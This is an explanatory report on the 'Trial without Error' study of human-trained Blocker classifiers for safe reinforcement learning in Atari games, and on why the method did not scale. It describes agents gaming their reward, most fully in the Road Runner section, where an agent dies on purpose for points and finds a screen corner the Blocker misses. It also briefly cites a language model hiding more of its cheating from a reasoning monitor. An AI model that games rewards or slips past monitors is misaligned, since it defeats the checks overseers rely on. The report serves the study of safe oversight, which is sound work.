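# "Trial without Error": human intervention for safe reinforcement learning, and why it did not scale

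## How the scheme worked, and where it succeeded

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the current situation (the *state*), picks an *action*, and receives a number (the *reward*) that scores the result. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's reward over time. The environment is usually written as a Markov decision process, M = (S, A, T, R, γ), where S and A are the possible states and actions, T gives the probability of each next state, R is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

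Most RL agents are "model-free", meaning they build no internal model of how their environment works. Such an agent can learn that an action is harmful only by trying that action, or a similar one, and receiving a bad reward. These errors are harmless in a video game, but a car that learned this way would have to hit pedestrians before it learned to avoid them.

In *Trial without Error* (July 2017), William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans proposed putting a person between the agent and its environment. In their scheme, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), the person watches the agent for about four hours and stops any action that must not happen. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then takes over. HIRL prevented every forbidden action in the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders and most of them in Road Runner, but the team calculated that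 harder games would need years of human watching.

The idea predated *Trial without Error*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed human checks on risky actions as one route to safe exploration, but warned that an agent might take too many such actions, or take them too fast, for people to judge. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which Stuhlmüller and Evans co-wrote, set out the blocking protocol and tried it on a simplified Pong, with a short program in place of the human.

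Saunders and colleagues thought no method of making an agent safer without a person watching was sufficient. Programmers can write rules against dangerous actions, but only for accidents they can foresee. An agent can make its mistakes in simulation, but nobody can simulate people accurately, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. An agent can also start by imitating a careful human, but any difference between its behaviour and the human's may be dangerous, and further training can bring dangerous behaviour back.

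### From human overseer to Blocker

In HIRL, a catastrophic action is one the overseer considers unacceptable in all circumstances, so the scheme needs no formal theory of harm. Hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, whereas driving too slowly is a mistake the agent may make while it learns. The agent counts as safe only if it never takes a catastrophic action during training, even in the first minute.

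In the first stage, the Human Oversight phase, the agent proposes an action *a* in state *s*, and a human reviews it before it reaches the environment. If the human accepts it, the action goes through and the agent gets the ordinary reward. If the pair (*s*, *a*) is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action *a\** to the environment instead and replaces the reward for *a\** with a penalty, *r\**, which teaches the agent to stop proposing the catastrophic action. Evans's talk slides, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, include an example from Pong. The agent proposes "down" and the human allows it. The agent, now lower on the screen, proposes "down" again, and the human blocks the move and sends "up".

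While the human supervises, the software stores each pair (*s*, *a*) and labels it as blocked or not. These labelled pairs train the Blocker, a convolutional neural network (a type suited to images). The Blocker takes a colour image of the game and the proposed action, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the action is to be catastrophic. The network was small even by 2017 standards, with two convolutional layers of four filters each in the Pong version. Its input was more detailed than the agent's, since the Pong agent received only a grey image of 42 by 42 pixels.

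The Blocker's false negatives, which let catastrophes through, are much worse than its false positives, which only deny the agent harmless moves. Saunders and colleagues first trained the network with the usual cross-entropy loss, then accounted for this difference in severity by choosing a threshold and blocking every action that scored above it. Their method was to start with a very low threshold, which blocks far too much, and raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game.

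The human stops supervising once the Blocker does well on labelled examples held back from its training. The Blocker then checks every action and gives the penalties for as long as the agent runs. The Blocker's weights stay fixed while the agent keeps learning. The scheme acts only on what passes between agent and environment, so it makes no assumptions about the agent's learning algorithm, and a Blocker trained with one agent can guard another.

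A Blocker must also replace each action it stops. Ideally it would learn which replacement the human would choose, but Saunders and colleagues thought this harder learning problem was unlikely to change their conclusions, so they used a simple rule for each game. In Pong, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, the Blocker removed "fire" from the agent's action, so a ship moving left while shooting just moved left. In Road Runner, the agent received its penalty and had to choose again until it picked an action the Blocker allowed. The Blocker never stopped the action with the lowest score, so at least one action was always available.

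### Three games and their stipulated catastrophes

An agent's death in an Atari game does no real harm, so the experimenters chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle into a strip near the bottom of the screen, which the normal rules allow. In Space Invaders, it meant shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, losing a life on Level 1. The Pong and Road Runner agents used A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The Space Invaders agent used Double DQN, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

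Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agent themselves, with the games slowed down enough for a person to follow. This phase lasted 4.5 hours according to the paper's description of the procedure, but four hours according to its abstract. The Blocker then oversaw the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

Space Invaders needed an extra step. The ship starts at the left of the screen, and once the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier a few times, the agent started hiding beyond that barrier, where it risked no penalty. For many episodes it never went near the other two barriers, so the human had no chance to label shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours. Instead, they started some episodes with the ship in the centre or on the right, then returned to the normal start after the labelling was done. The fix was easy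 because they controlled the game and knew which situations were missing from the data, but an overseer in a less familiar environment might lack both that control and that knowledge.

All the catastrophes were also *locally avoidable*, which means that changing the action just before the event is enough to prevent it. In Pong, a paddle at the edge of the forbidden strip can still move up. This made the overseer's job easier, because they only had to see that a catastrophe was imminent and know one action that would prevent it. Preventing lost points would have required reading the game well, since the decisive error often came hundreds of frames earlier and no move could save the point once the ball was about to pass.

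The 2017 experiments succeeded against dangers that an agent could easily avoid at the last moment, and did not test hazards that require earlier action. In his slides, Evans gives the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road, where braking at the last moment achieves nothing. He also concedes that in some Atari games an agent could avoid every death only by playing very well from the start. He suggested that overseers could leave a wide margin and block actions well before they become dangerous, which might also make the rule easier for a classifier to learn. In Pong and Space Invaders, the team had also picked catastrophes that would be simple for a classifier to recognise.

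### Zero catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders

Within those limits the scheme worked. The agents in Pong and Space Invaders learned to play well and caused no catastrophes, either during human oversight or afterwards. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The contrast is less dramatic than it sounds, because ordinary Pong gives an agent no reason to stay out of the strip. Space Invaders does give a reason to spare the barriers, but the agents never played well enough to learn it. The figure does show that the agents would not have avoided catastrophes without oversight.

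Blocking changes the transition function T, because the game responds to the overseer's substitute action instead of the agent's choice. Saunders and colleagues saw no harm to learning from this change. Their HIRL agents improved faster, and scored better overall, than agents that received penalties without being blocked. However, Evans's slides describe an earlier version of the Pong experiment in which an over-cautious Blocker stopped some safe moves and the agent finished with a slightly lower score.

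The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained with. Saunders and colleagues attached it to A3C agents with different architectures and settings, to a Double DQN agent, and to a "catastrophe loving" agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the strip, and all the agents still mastered the game. The result for the last agent is the most telling, because that agent had learned to head for the strip.

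The result in Pong may be limited evidence for the method, because the rule there depends on little more than the height of the paddle and the direction of the move. Evans's slides include a check of what an early Blocker had learned. The human had kept the paddle away from the strip, so the training data held no frames from inside it. When shown such frames, the network correctly blocked every "down" move, but it also blocked most "up" moves, which would have taken the paddle out of the strip. The network had learned something close to "this area is bad", which is a good enough rule when the danger is a single strip of the screen. Deaths in Road Runner take more forms, and the Blocker failed to prevent some of them.

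The saving in human time was real too. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in *Trial without Error*, a short conference version of the paper, reported that a person labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours. Watching all five million frames of training would, by their estimate, have taken 125 hours. (At 10,000 frames an hour the answer should be 500. The lower figure makes sense if the person judges only every fourth frame, which is how often this agent chose a new action.)

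### Why a penalty alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues tested whether blocking was necessary, given that the agent also learned from penalties. Without blocking, a large enough penalty would not prevent the first few catastrophes, but it could quickly bring the rate down to zero. Their comparison agent, the Reward Shaping baseline, began under a human who blocked its catastrophic actions. After that, it still received a penalty for each catastrophic action, but the actions were no longer blocked.

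"Trial without Error" gave its baseline agents large penalties for catastrophes. In Pong the penalty was 46 points larger than the best total that an unrestricted agent achieved, and in Road Runner it was 15,000 points larger, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. The comparison was weaker in Space Invaders, where the Double DQN agent trained on rewards clipped to +1 or −1, which ruled out a penalty of that size. The baseline agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

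Chance or forgetting could explain why an agent keeps taking an action whose penalty exceeds any reward it could win. An A3C agent picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, so even a very unlikely action will eventually come up. A neural network can also lose something it has learned as it trains on new experience, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. To tell the two explanations apart, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the HIRL agent in Pong *attempted* a catastrophe, blocked or not. They then removed the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and removed the learning by setting the learning rate to zero.

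| How the agent picks actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices while it was still learning increased the rate of attempted catastrophes. The rate fell only when learning stopped. An agent that had stopped learning but still picked actions at random made a few attempts, so chance plays a part, but it accounts for the smaller share. The team also found that after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

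The paper does not explain why the rate is higher in the second row. A plausible reason is that an agent choosing at random will try the bad action while its probability is still modest, and the penalty then corrects the agent early. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest gets no penalty until the bad action has become that action.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described the cycle in which an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, forgets, and repeats it. Once the agent avoids the catastrophe, it stops gathering new examples of it. The old examples drop out of its training data or shrink to a negligible share, and nothing keeps the policy from drifting back. In their toy game Adventure Seeker, a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it steps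 off the edge. A DQN agent quickly learned to stop short of the edge, but with more training it began always moving uphill and died again. Saunders gave the same account in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), with the example of a self-driving car that forgets that running people over is bad and has to do it a few more times to relearn this.

The mechanism lies in the way a neural network stores what it learns. The same weights serve many situations, so a correction made for one can disturb the answer for another. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, write this out for a single training step. Let f(x) be the network's output for situation x, and suppose it trains on another situation, x′. To a first approximation,

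change in f(x) ≈ −α · L′ · ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

where α is the learning rate, L′ is the slope of the error at x′, and the last term measures how far the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. The network would forget nothing if that term were zero for every pair of different situations, and in ordinary networks it is not. Thousands of updates on safe play can therefore shift the network's answer at the edge of the forbidden strip, even though the agent never goes there. With α at zero the change vanishes, as in the last two rows of the table.

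In the Pong test, freezing the weights shows that continued updates cause the relapses, but not that the relapses happen because the agent has stopped seeing catastrophes. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that a typical DQN agent on Atari changes its preferred action in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates, most likely because the updates are so noisy. That result concerns agents that estimate values, and the Pong agent was of a different type, but similar noise could produce some of the same swings. Under either explanation, the penalty is a poor safeguard because it depends on the agent remembering it.

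Lipton and colleagues responded to the problem by training a separate network to remember dangerous states. Their "fear model" estimates the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps, and it trains on a store of dangerous states that the agent's later experience cannot displace. Its output lowers the agent's estimate of how good a state is. The Blocker follows the same principle that the part of the system that recognizes danger should be separate from the part that keeps changing. But the fear model can learn from catastrophes only after they happen, and it discourages dangerous actions without blocking them. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher than ordinary agents but died about as often.

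Later work has not removed the difficulty. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated robots whose bodies or tasks changed during training. Existing methods generally failed to respect safety limits and avoid forgetting at the same time, even though the limits applied only on average, a much laxer standard than zero catastrophes. More encouragingly, *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning erodes their earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, but reducing forgetting is still not enough when an overseer can accept no lapses.

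HIRL's Blocker must always stay on and be right every time. The Pong agent kept attempting catastrophes about once every 100,000 frames, even after it had mastered the game. Over ten million frames, that is roughly a hundred attempts, and the Blocker would have let a catastrophe through if it had missed any of them.

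## Road Runner: how the agent found deaths the Blocker missed

Road Runner takes its characters from a Warner Bros. cartoon. The player steers the Road Runner, a fast bird, through a side-scrolling landscape while the Coyote chases it. Eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote earn points. The bird loses a life mainly by touching the Coyote, which it can easily avoid on Level 1 by running away. The agent could therefore easily follow the rule against dying on Level 1, but it could earn more points by breaking it.

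### The Score Exploit

If the Road Runner dies at a precise moment, the game sends it back to repeat part of Level 1. An agent that has learned Level 1 but not Level 2, which takes much longer to master, scores more by repeating Level 1 than by going on to Level 2, so it learns to die on purpose. Saunders and colleagues call this the Score Exploit.

"Trial without Error" credits the observation to Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, although that paper does not mention dying. An appendix to the 2016 paper sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore, and lists Road Runner among eight games with a "score exploit", which it defines as maximizing the score without achieving the game's stated objective. All eight are in the "easy" group, where an agent can find a high-scoring policy just by trying an occasional random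 action, so this kind of exploit is not hard to find.

The two papers differ on how good the exploit is. Bellemare and colleagues describe such behaviour as optimal if only the score counts. Saunders and colleagues call it a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score but a very different policy would score higher. If Saunders and colleagues are right, an agent that mastered Level 2 would no longer need the exploit. But an agent that keeps replaying Level 1 gets little practice at Level 2.

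The exploit also depends on how the experimenters define an episode, the stretch of play over which the agent adds up its rewards. Some Atari experiments treat each life as a separate episode. The points from the replay would then fall in the next episode, and the agent would gain nothing by dying.

### The failure and the repair

A Blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would also have removed the Score Exploit. The first Blocker that Saunders and colleagues describe in detail seemed to come close. Early in training the death rate was very low, apart from a few spikes. The agent's score fell during the spikes, so although the Blocker had failed to prevent these deaths, the agent was not using them to gain points.

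After about 16 million frames the death rate rose and stayed high, almost matching that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker was still stopping the usual version of the exploit, but the agent had found another. The agent moved along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner, then stayed there until the Coyote killed it. Frames with the bird at the top of the screen look different from other frames, and the team presumed that this misled the Blocker. An even earlier version of the Blocker had also failed, against different tricks.

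The team then checked the labels on the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting the ones they found, and retrained the network. The death rate dropped sharply but did not reach zero. The figures in the last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates, not counted in the experiment.

| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Frames per death | Deaths in ten million frames |
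|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 | 50,000 |
| Failed Blocker | 0.002 | 500 | 20,000 |
| Repaired Blocker | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The paper reports that the repaired Blocker cut deaths by a factor of 50 compared with no oversight, and by a factor of 20 compared with the failed Blocker. The 0.002 figure is an average, which is presumably why it is well below the rate the agent reached after it found the new exploit. A thousand deaths in ten million frames is a large improvement for a game-playing agent, but it does not meet HIRL's standard of zero deaths.

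It is not obvious why the repair worked. If the Blocker failed because its training data contained no deaths in the top right corner, correcting old labels would not have added one. Perhaps the data did include mislabeled frames from near the top of the screen, or perhaps cleaner labels elsewhere helped the network learn a better general rule for when the Coyote is dangerous. The paper does not specify which labels were wrong, but according to its appendix, the team cleaned them by reviewing whole episodes and checking frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human's label.

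That procedure shows a weakness in how the scheme gets its data. The labels come from a person watching a game for hours, and a person who reacts slightly late will mark a fatal action as safe. Checking the labels took only twenty minutes, but the team knew to do it only because the agent had already died thousands of times. An overseer guarding against real accidents could not rely on deaths to reveal the problem.

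Another weak point in the Road Runner set-up was how the Blocker replaced the actions it stopped. In Pong it used a fixed substitute that was safe regardless of the classifier's output, but in Road Runner the substitute was any action the Blocker accepted, so its safety depended on the same classifier. The Blocker also always allowed the action with the lowest score, even if it was fatal. Saunders and colleagues do not break down the remaining deaths, so we can't tell how many came from this rule and how many from ordinary false negatives.

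### How a fixed classifier got worse

The failed Blocker's weights did not change during the run, so its sudden decline must have come from a change in the agent's behaviour. The Blocker had learned from the situations that a beginner gets into. As the agent improved, it reached new situations, which the Blocker had to judge without relevant examples. Such a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is later used on is called *distributional shift*.

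A short formula shows why a good test result early on gave so little protection. Let K be the set of state-action pairs that cause a death and that the Blocker lets through. Let d(s, a) be the share of frames in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Then

deaths per frame = the sum of d(s, a) over all pairs in K.

K is fixed once the Blocker's training ends, but d changes whenever the agent's policy does. Testing the Blocker on held-out frames from the oversight phase estimates this sum for the beginner agent's d. The estimate can be close to zero even if K is large, as long as the beginner rarely visits states in K.

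Ordinary distributional shift would make the agent occasionally reach pairs in K, as it seems to have done during the early spikes. The reward made the problem much worse. When the Blocker missed a fatal action, the agent received no penalty, and if the timing was right, it also got to replay Level 1 for more points. Training reinforced these actions, which increased d on the pairs in K that earned the most reward.

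Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that cause a classifier to make a mistake. The term usually refers to inputs that an attacker has designed, often by studying the classifier. The Road Runner agent instead tried actions partly at random, and its learning algorithm reinforced the ones that led to more points. This process required no information about the Blocker and no intent to deceive it.

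A stricter threshold might not have helped either. If the network assigned a very low probability of danger to waiting in the corner, only a threshold low enough to block most actions in the game would have stopped the agent from waiting there.

### Why the Pong Blocker held

The Pong Blocker stopped every attempt by an agent trained to seek out the forbidden strip, so an adversarial agent alone does not explain the failure in Road Runner. One difference is that catastrophes are more varied in Road Runner. In Pong, the paddle can enter the strip only by moving down from just above it, and the training data covered that event well. In Road Runner, the Coyote can catch the Road Runner in many places, and whether an action is fatal depends on both their positions. Waiting, for example, is fatal only when the Coyote is close. The amount of training data does not explain the different results,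 since the paper's figures imply that the Pong Blocker also trained on about 20,000 frames.

The other difference is that in Road Runner the incentive to die lasted for the whole run. The "catastrophe loving" Pong agent had earned its rewards for entering the strip before the test, in a modified version of the game. During the test it apparently played under the normal rules, which give no points for entering the strip, so it began with a bad habit but would have gained nothing by finding a gap in the Blocker.

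Space Invaders did not provide a test of this kind either. A player can gain from shooting a slit through a barrier and firing at the enemy from behind it, but Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that their agent used this strategy. Road Runner was therefore the only one of the three games in which the agents were known to benefit from the forbidden outcome. It also had the most varied catastrophes, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of these two factors. The early spikes suggest that variety alone was enough to produce some errors, and the lasting rise after 16 million frames suggests that the reward caused one of those errors to keep recurring.

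Two further experiments could have separated the factors. One would reward a Pong agent for entering the strip while the Blocker is running, to see whether it finds a gap in the Blocker over millions of frames. The other would end the Road Runner episode at each death, so that the agent no longer gains by dying, and count how many deaths the failed Blocker still lets through.

### Nearest unblocked strategies and the proposed remedies

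The team saw the failure as a case of the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Penalizing one undesirable strategy does not remove the agent's incentive to use it, so the agent may move to a similar strategy that the penalty does not cover. In Road Runner, the Blocker stopped the agent from dying for points in the usual way, and the agent found another way to do it. The team thought human intervention could still correct such behaviour when a person can recognize and block it, but warned that an agent exploring at random will eventually try any bad action an imperfect Blocker allows.

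Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a similar effect in a small training run that put pressure directly on a language model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms associated with cheating on the task became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the share of cheats that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As one remedy, Saunders and colleagues proposed that the human return to label new examples for the Blocker whenever the agent began to reach unfamiliar states, instead of stopping after a single oversight phase. The human would not always have to watch live. In some environments, the software could block any action that seemed to lead to an unfamiliar state and send it to a human to judge its safety later.

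This approach seems well suited to the Road Runner failure, because the top of the screen was visually distinctive. But the software would need to recognize every dangerous new state. Unnecessary calls to the human would be acceptable, but a single missed state might lead to a catastrophe. The team considered building such a reliable detector an open problem. An agent that gains reward by dying would also benefit from finding any state that both the detector and the Blocker miss.

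"Trial without Error" also proposes *red-teaming*, in which people construct dangerous examples that are hard for the Blocker to classify. For a chatbot, the red team would write many kinds of offensive messages. For a self-driving car, it would stage dangerous driving on a closed track or in a very realistic simulator. The Blocker would train on the examples it got wrong, and the red team would then try to make the new version fail. This could also give the Blocker early examples of catastrophes that the agent would otherwise reach only after long training.

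In Road Runner, a red team could have steered the bird into every part of the screen and let the Coyote catch it, which would probably have revealed the problem in the corner. "Trial without Error" did not test this, and it would be harder in an environment where nobody can list the places to try. Later researchers also tried to build more robust classifiers.

### The case as an example of specification gaming

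The Road Runner agent has since become a stock example of *specification gaming*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples at DeepMind. In a later copy of their list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, the entry for Road Runner credits Saunders and colleagues and explains that the agent dies deliberately "to avoid losing in level 2".

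The original paper gives a slightly different explanation, that the agent dies because replaying Level 1 earns more points than playing Level 2. Doing badly on Level 2 is part of the reason, but the agent is not trying to avoid a loss. A designer who believed the list and wanted to fix the behaviour might reduce the penalty for losing on Level 2, but the agent would still earn extra points by replaying Level 1.

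The entry also leaves out the Blocker, so it records the familiar exploit but not how the agent got around a safeguard. A closer match to that part of the story is the list's entry on a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier trained to tell pictures of success from pictures of failure. The robot found a peculiar way of moving its arm that the classifier scored as certain success, even though the object was still in the wrong place. The classifier had never been trained on that kind of failure.

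Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to errors in how designers specify a task rather than flaws in the learning algorithm. They expect these errors to matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss. Road Runner had two such errors. The game's score rewarded dying, and the Blocker, which was supposed to make up for this, had not learned to recognize every fatal action. The agent could exploit both errors at once.

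## The cost in human hours

The Road Runner Blocker might have worked with more examples of how the bird could die. But a person has to watch the agent long enough to collect those examples, and Saunders and colleagues doubted that the scheme would scale mainly because of how long they calculated this would take.

### The formula

Let C be the time a person spends overseeing the agent, and N_all the number of observations the person labels in that time. An observation is a game state together with the action the agent proposes. If a label takes t_human seconds on average, then

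C = t_human × N_all

Most observations are safe, and the Blocker also needs some number of dangerous ones, N_cat, before it can recognize danger reliably. Let ρ be the number of observations the person has to label for each catastrophe the agent attempts. Then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, a human took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 of these attempts for training. Multiplying these figures gives 15,936 seconds of human labeling, or about 4.4 hours. The Blocker needed few examples because the rule was so simple, and they came up often because a new agent keeps steering into the forbidden strip.

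The formula treats all catastrophes as interchangeable, which they often aren't. In Space Invaders, shots at two of the three barriers were so rare that the team changed the ship's starting position to avoid an estimated 70 hours of labelling. At their rate for that game, 0.36 seconds per frame, 70 hours comes to about 700,000 frames. If the Blocker needs N_k examples of each kind of catastrophe k, and one turns up every ρ_k observations, a better estimate is

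C ≈ t_human × (the largest value of ρ_k × N_k)

The rarest kind of catastrophe can determine how long a person has to watch. The Road Runner agent took about 16 million frames to find its fatal corner, and a person watching every frame until then, at the Pong rate, would have needed 148 days.

### Why a safer agent can cost more

After about 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid the strip, and ρ rose from 166 to around 100,000. Saunders and colleagues considered what would happen if they started with such an agent, already trained in a similar game. They could still want a Blocker, since the agent's caution might not carry over. Teaching the Blocker the same simple rule would then take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of labelling without a break.

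The figure of 110 days is rough. In a draft of the calculation in his slides, Evans puts the new ρ at about 10,000 in one sentence and uses 100,000 in the next. The lower value would give 11 days. Either way, overseeing a better-behaved agent takes more human hours because it makes fewer of the mistakes that the Blocker has to learn from. An agent that learns faster can have the same effect. HIRL adds to the problem by penalizing blocked actions, which teaches the agent to avoid the mistakes the Blocker needs as examples.

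Reusing a Blocker across agents could partly solve this problem. The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained with, so the team could have trained it on a clumsy agent for four hours and then attached it to the careful one. This approach fails when some of the relevant dangers lie in places that only a skilled agent reaches.

### A year of Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a maze of rooms and rarely scores points. Saunders and colleagues supposed that walking off a ledge and dying counted as a catastrophe. They estimated that the algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that overseeing this would take a person "at least a year".

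The estimate of 100 million frames is based on work by Bellemare and colleagues, who gave their agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. After 50 million frames, it had visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, while an agent without the bonus had visited two. The estimate was therefore reasonable for an agent designed to explore, but much too low for an ordinary one.

The number of years depends on how quickly the person labels observations. The team assumed that each label takes at least 0.1 seconds.

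| Seconds per frame | Watching day and night | Working 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the assumed minimum) | 116 days | 1.4 years |
| 0.36 (Space Invaders) | 1.1 years | 5 years |
| 0.8 (Pong) | 2.5 years | 11 years |

Evans's slides give three years for 100 million frames, which implies a little under one second per frame.

From this, Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied environments such as Minecraft, and that new techniques would be needed. The claim about other Atari games is broad, since the calculation covered only one game, which is notoriously hard to explore. They still thought that the only way to guarantee safety during training was to have a human ready to intervene, or an automated overseer that was just as reliable.

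### The shorter account of 2018

The three-page conference version that Saunders and colleagues published in 2018 is more positive. It leaves out Road Runner, the formula and the Montezuma's Revenge estimate, and emphasizes the saving in Space Invaders, where four hours of labelling replaced an estimated 125 hours of full supervision. It ends with optimism about making HIRL more data-efficient and applying it to more complex environments.

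The two versions are consistent. The 2018 figures show how much time a Blocker saves compared with watching everything, while the 2017 extrapolation is about whether the remaining time would be practical in a harder game. The shorter 2018 version says that the method works when the catastrophes are simple, but it leaves out that the team tried a harder case and did not prevent all the deaths.

### Six proposed remedies

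The 2017 paper ends with six ways to reduce the human time. Saunders and colleagues link only some of them to a term in the formula, so some entries in the middle column are this report's interpretation.

| Remedy | What it would reduce | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blockers that learn from fewer examples | N_cat | The Blocker must still miss almost nothing |
| Agents that learn from less experience | N_all, because rare dangers appear sooner | ρ can rise as the agent learns to avoid danger |
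| Agents that seek out catastrophes early | ρ | The human has to stop many more attempts |
| Calling the human only near danger or in unfamiliar states | N_all, because the human skips safe stretches (a lower ρ) | The software must never fail to call |
| Explaining why an action is catastrophic | N_cat | Each label takes longer, so t_human rises |
| Agents that learn a model of their environment | N_cat, if the model can predict dangers nobody has tried | The model must be right about places the agent has never been |

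With a good enough model, an agent could explore safe regions and work out what would be fatal elsewhere. The team compared this to the way chemists avoid certain substances even if no human has ever been exposed to them.

The two remedies that concern how the agent learns can conflict. A fast learner reaches new rooms sooner, but it also stops making mistakes sooner. The team therefore suggested agents that explore systematically and aggressively at first, so that they attempt many catastrophes early, while the human is still there to block them.

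None of the six remedies reduces t_human. Saunders and colleagues considered people "intrinsically slow" and looked for savings in the number of labels instead.

### Live blocking and labels after the fact

A month before "Trial without Error" appeared, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that human feedback could take much less of people's time. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip with the better behaviour. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent trained to maximize it.

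Each comparison took a rater three to five seconds. Raters made 5,500 comparisons for Atari games, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of about 5,000 comparisons at $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

Live blocking can't use most of the methods that save time when people judge clips afterwards. A rater who works afterwards can skip nearly all of the footage, and the software can pick out the clips where its predictions are least certain. Several people can share the work while the agent plays at full speed. Evans also notes in the slides that a rater can view the frames in reverse, which helps when the cause of an accident is subtle. A live overseer who skips a frame may miss a catastrophe, and the game has to run slowly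 enough for a person to react.

A label given after an action cannot prevent it, so by the time a rater marks a clip of a car hitting a pedestrian as bad, the collision has already happened. Evans says such feedback can limit catastrophes to a finite number, which is weaker than HIRL's goal of zero catastrophes.

Christiano and colleagues also found that labels from the start of training were not enough. When they stopped collecting labels early, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. They normally collected labels throughout training, halving the rate each time the length of training doubled. On that schedule, training from one million steps to two million takes as many labels as training from two million to four million. HIRL's formula covers a single oversight phase, so the total for a scheme that brought the human back would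 also have to include the hours from every later phase.

### What faster learners change

Agents now need much less experience to learn many Atari games. The usual test, Atari 100k, gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, per game (*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, 2026). In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) report a score of 0.96 for their best agent, where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play. That score averages only the middle half of the results, and the agent still does much worse than people in some games.

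An overseer has to judge each decision once. Watching the whole two-hour run would take 22 hours at 0.8 seconds per decision, and less than three hours at 0.1 seconds. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists Pong and Road Runner among the 26 games. At the slower pace, a person could now block catastrophes in these games for the entire run in about three working days, without any Blocker.

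This makes human oversight of short training runs practical, but not the step in which a classifier takes over. If the agent keeps learning after two hours, someone or something has to keep watching it. By then the human's labels may not be enough to train a Blocker, since at a ρ of 100,000 the whole run would contain about one attempted catastrophe. Two hours may also be too short to reveal dangers that appear late in training. The Road Runner agent found its fatal corner only after about 40 times as many frames, though a faster learner might find it sooner.

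Atari 100k also leaves out games that need advanced exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The best scores on that game have risen a great deal since 2017, but the amount of play needed has not fallen by a similar degree. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built an agent called Wayfarer that teaches itself short skills, such as climbing down a ladder, and uses them to explore. Its median score was 5,108, above the human reference score of 4,753, but it trained for 200 million frames. After the first 800,000 frames, twice the Atari 100k budget, it had still seen only the first room, so an overseer would have had no ledges from other rooms to label.

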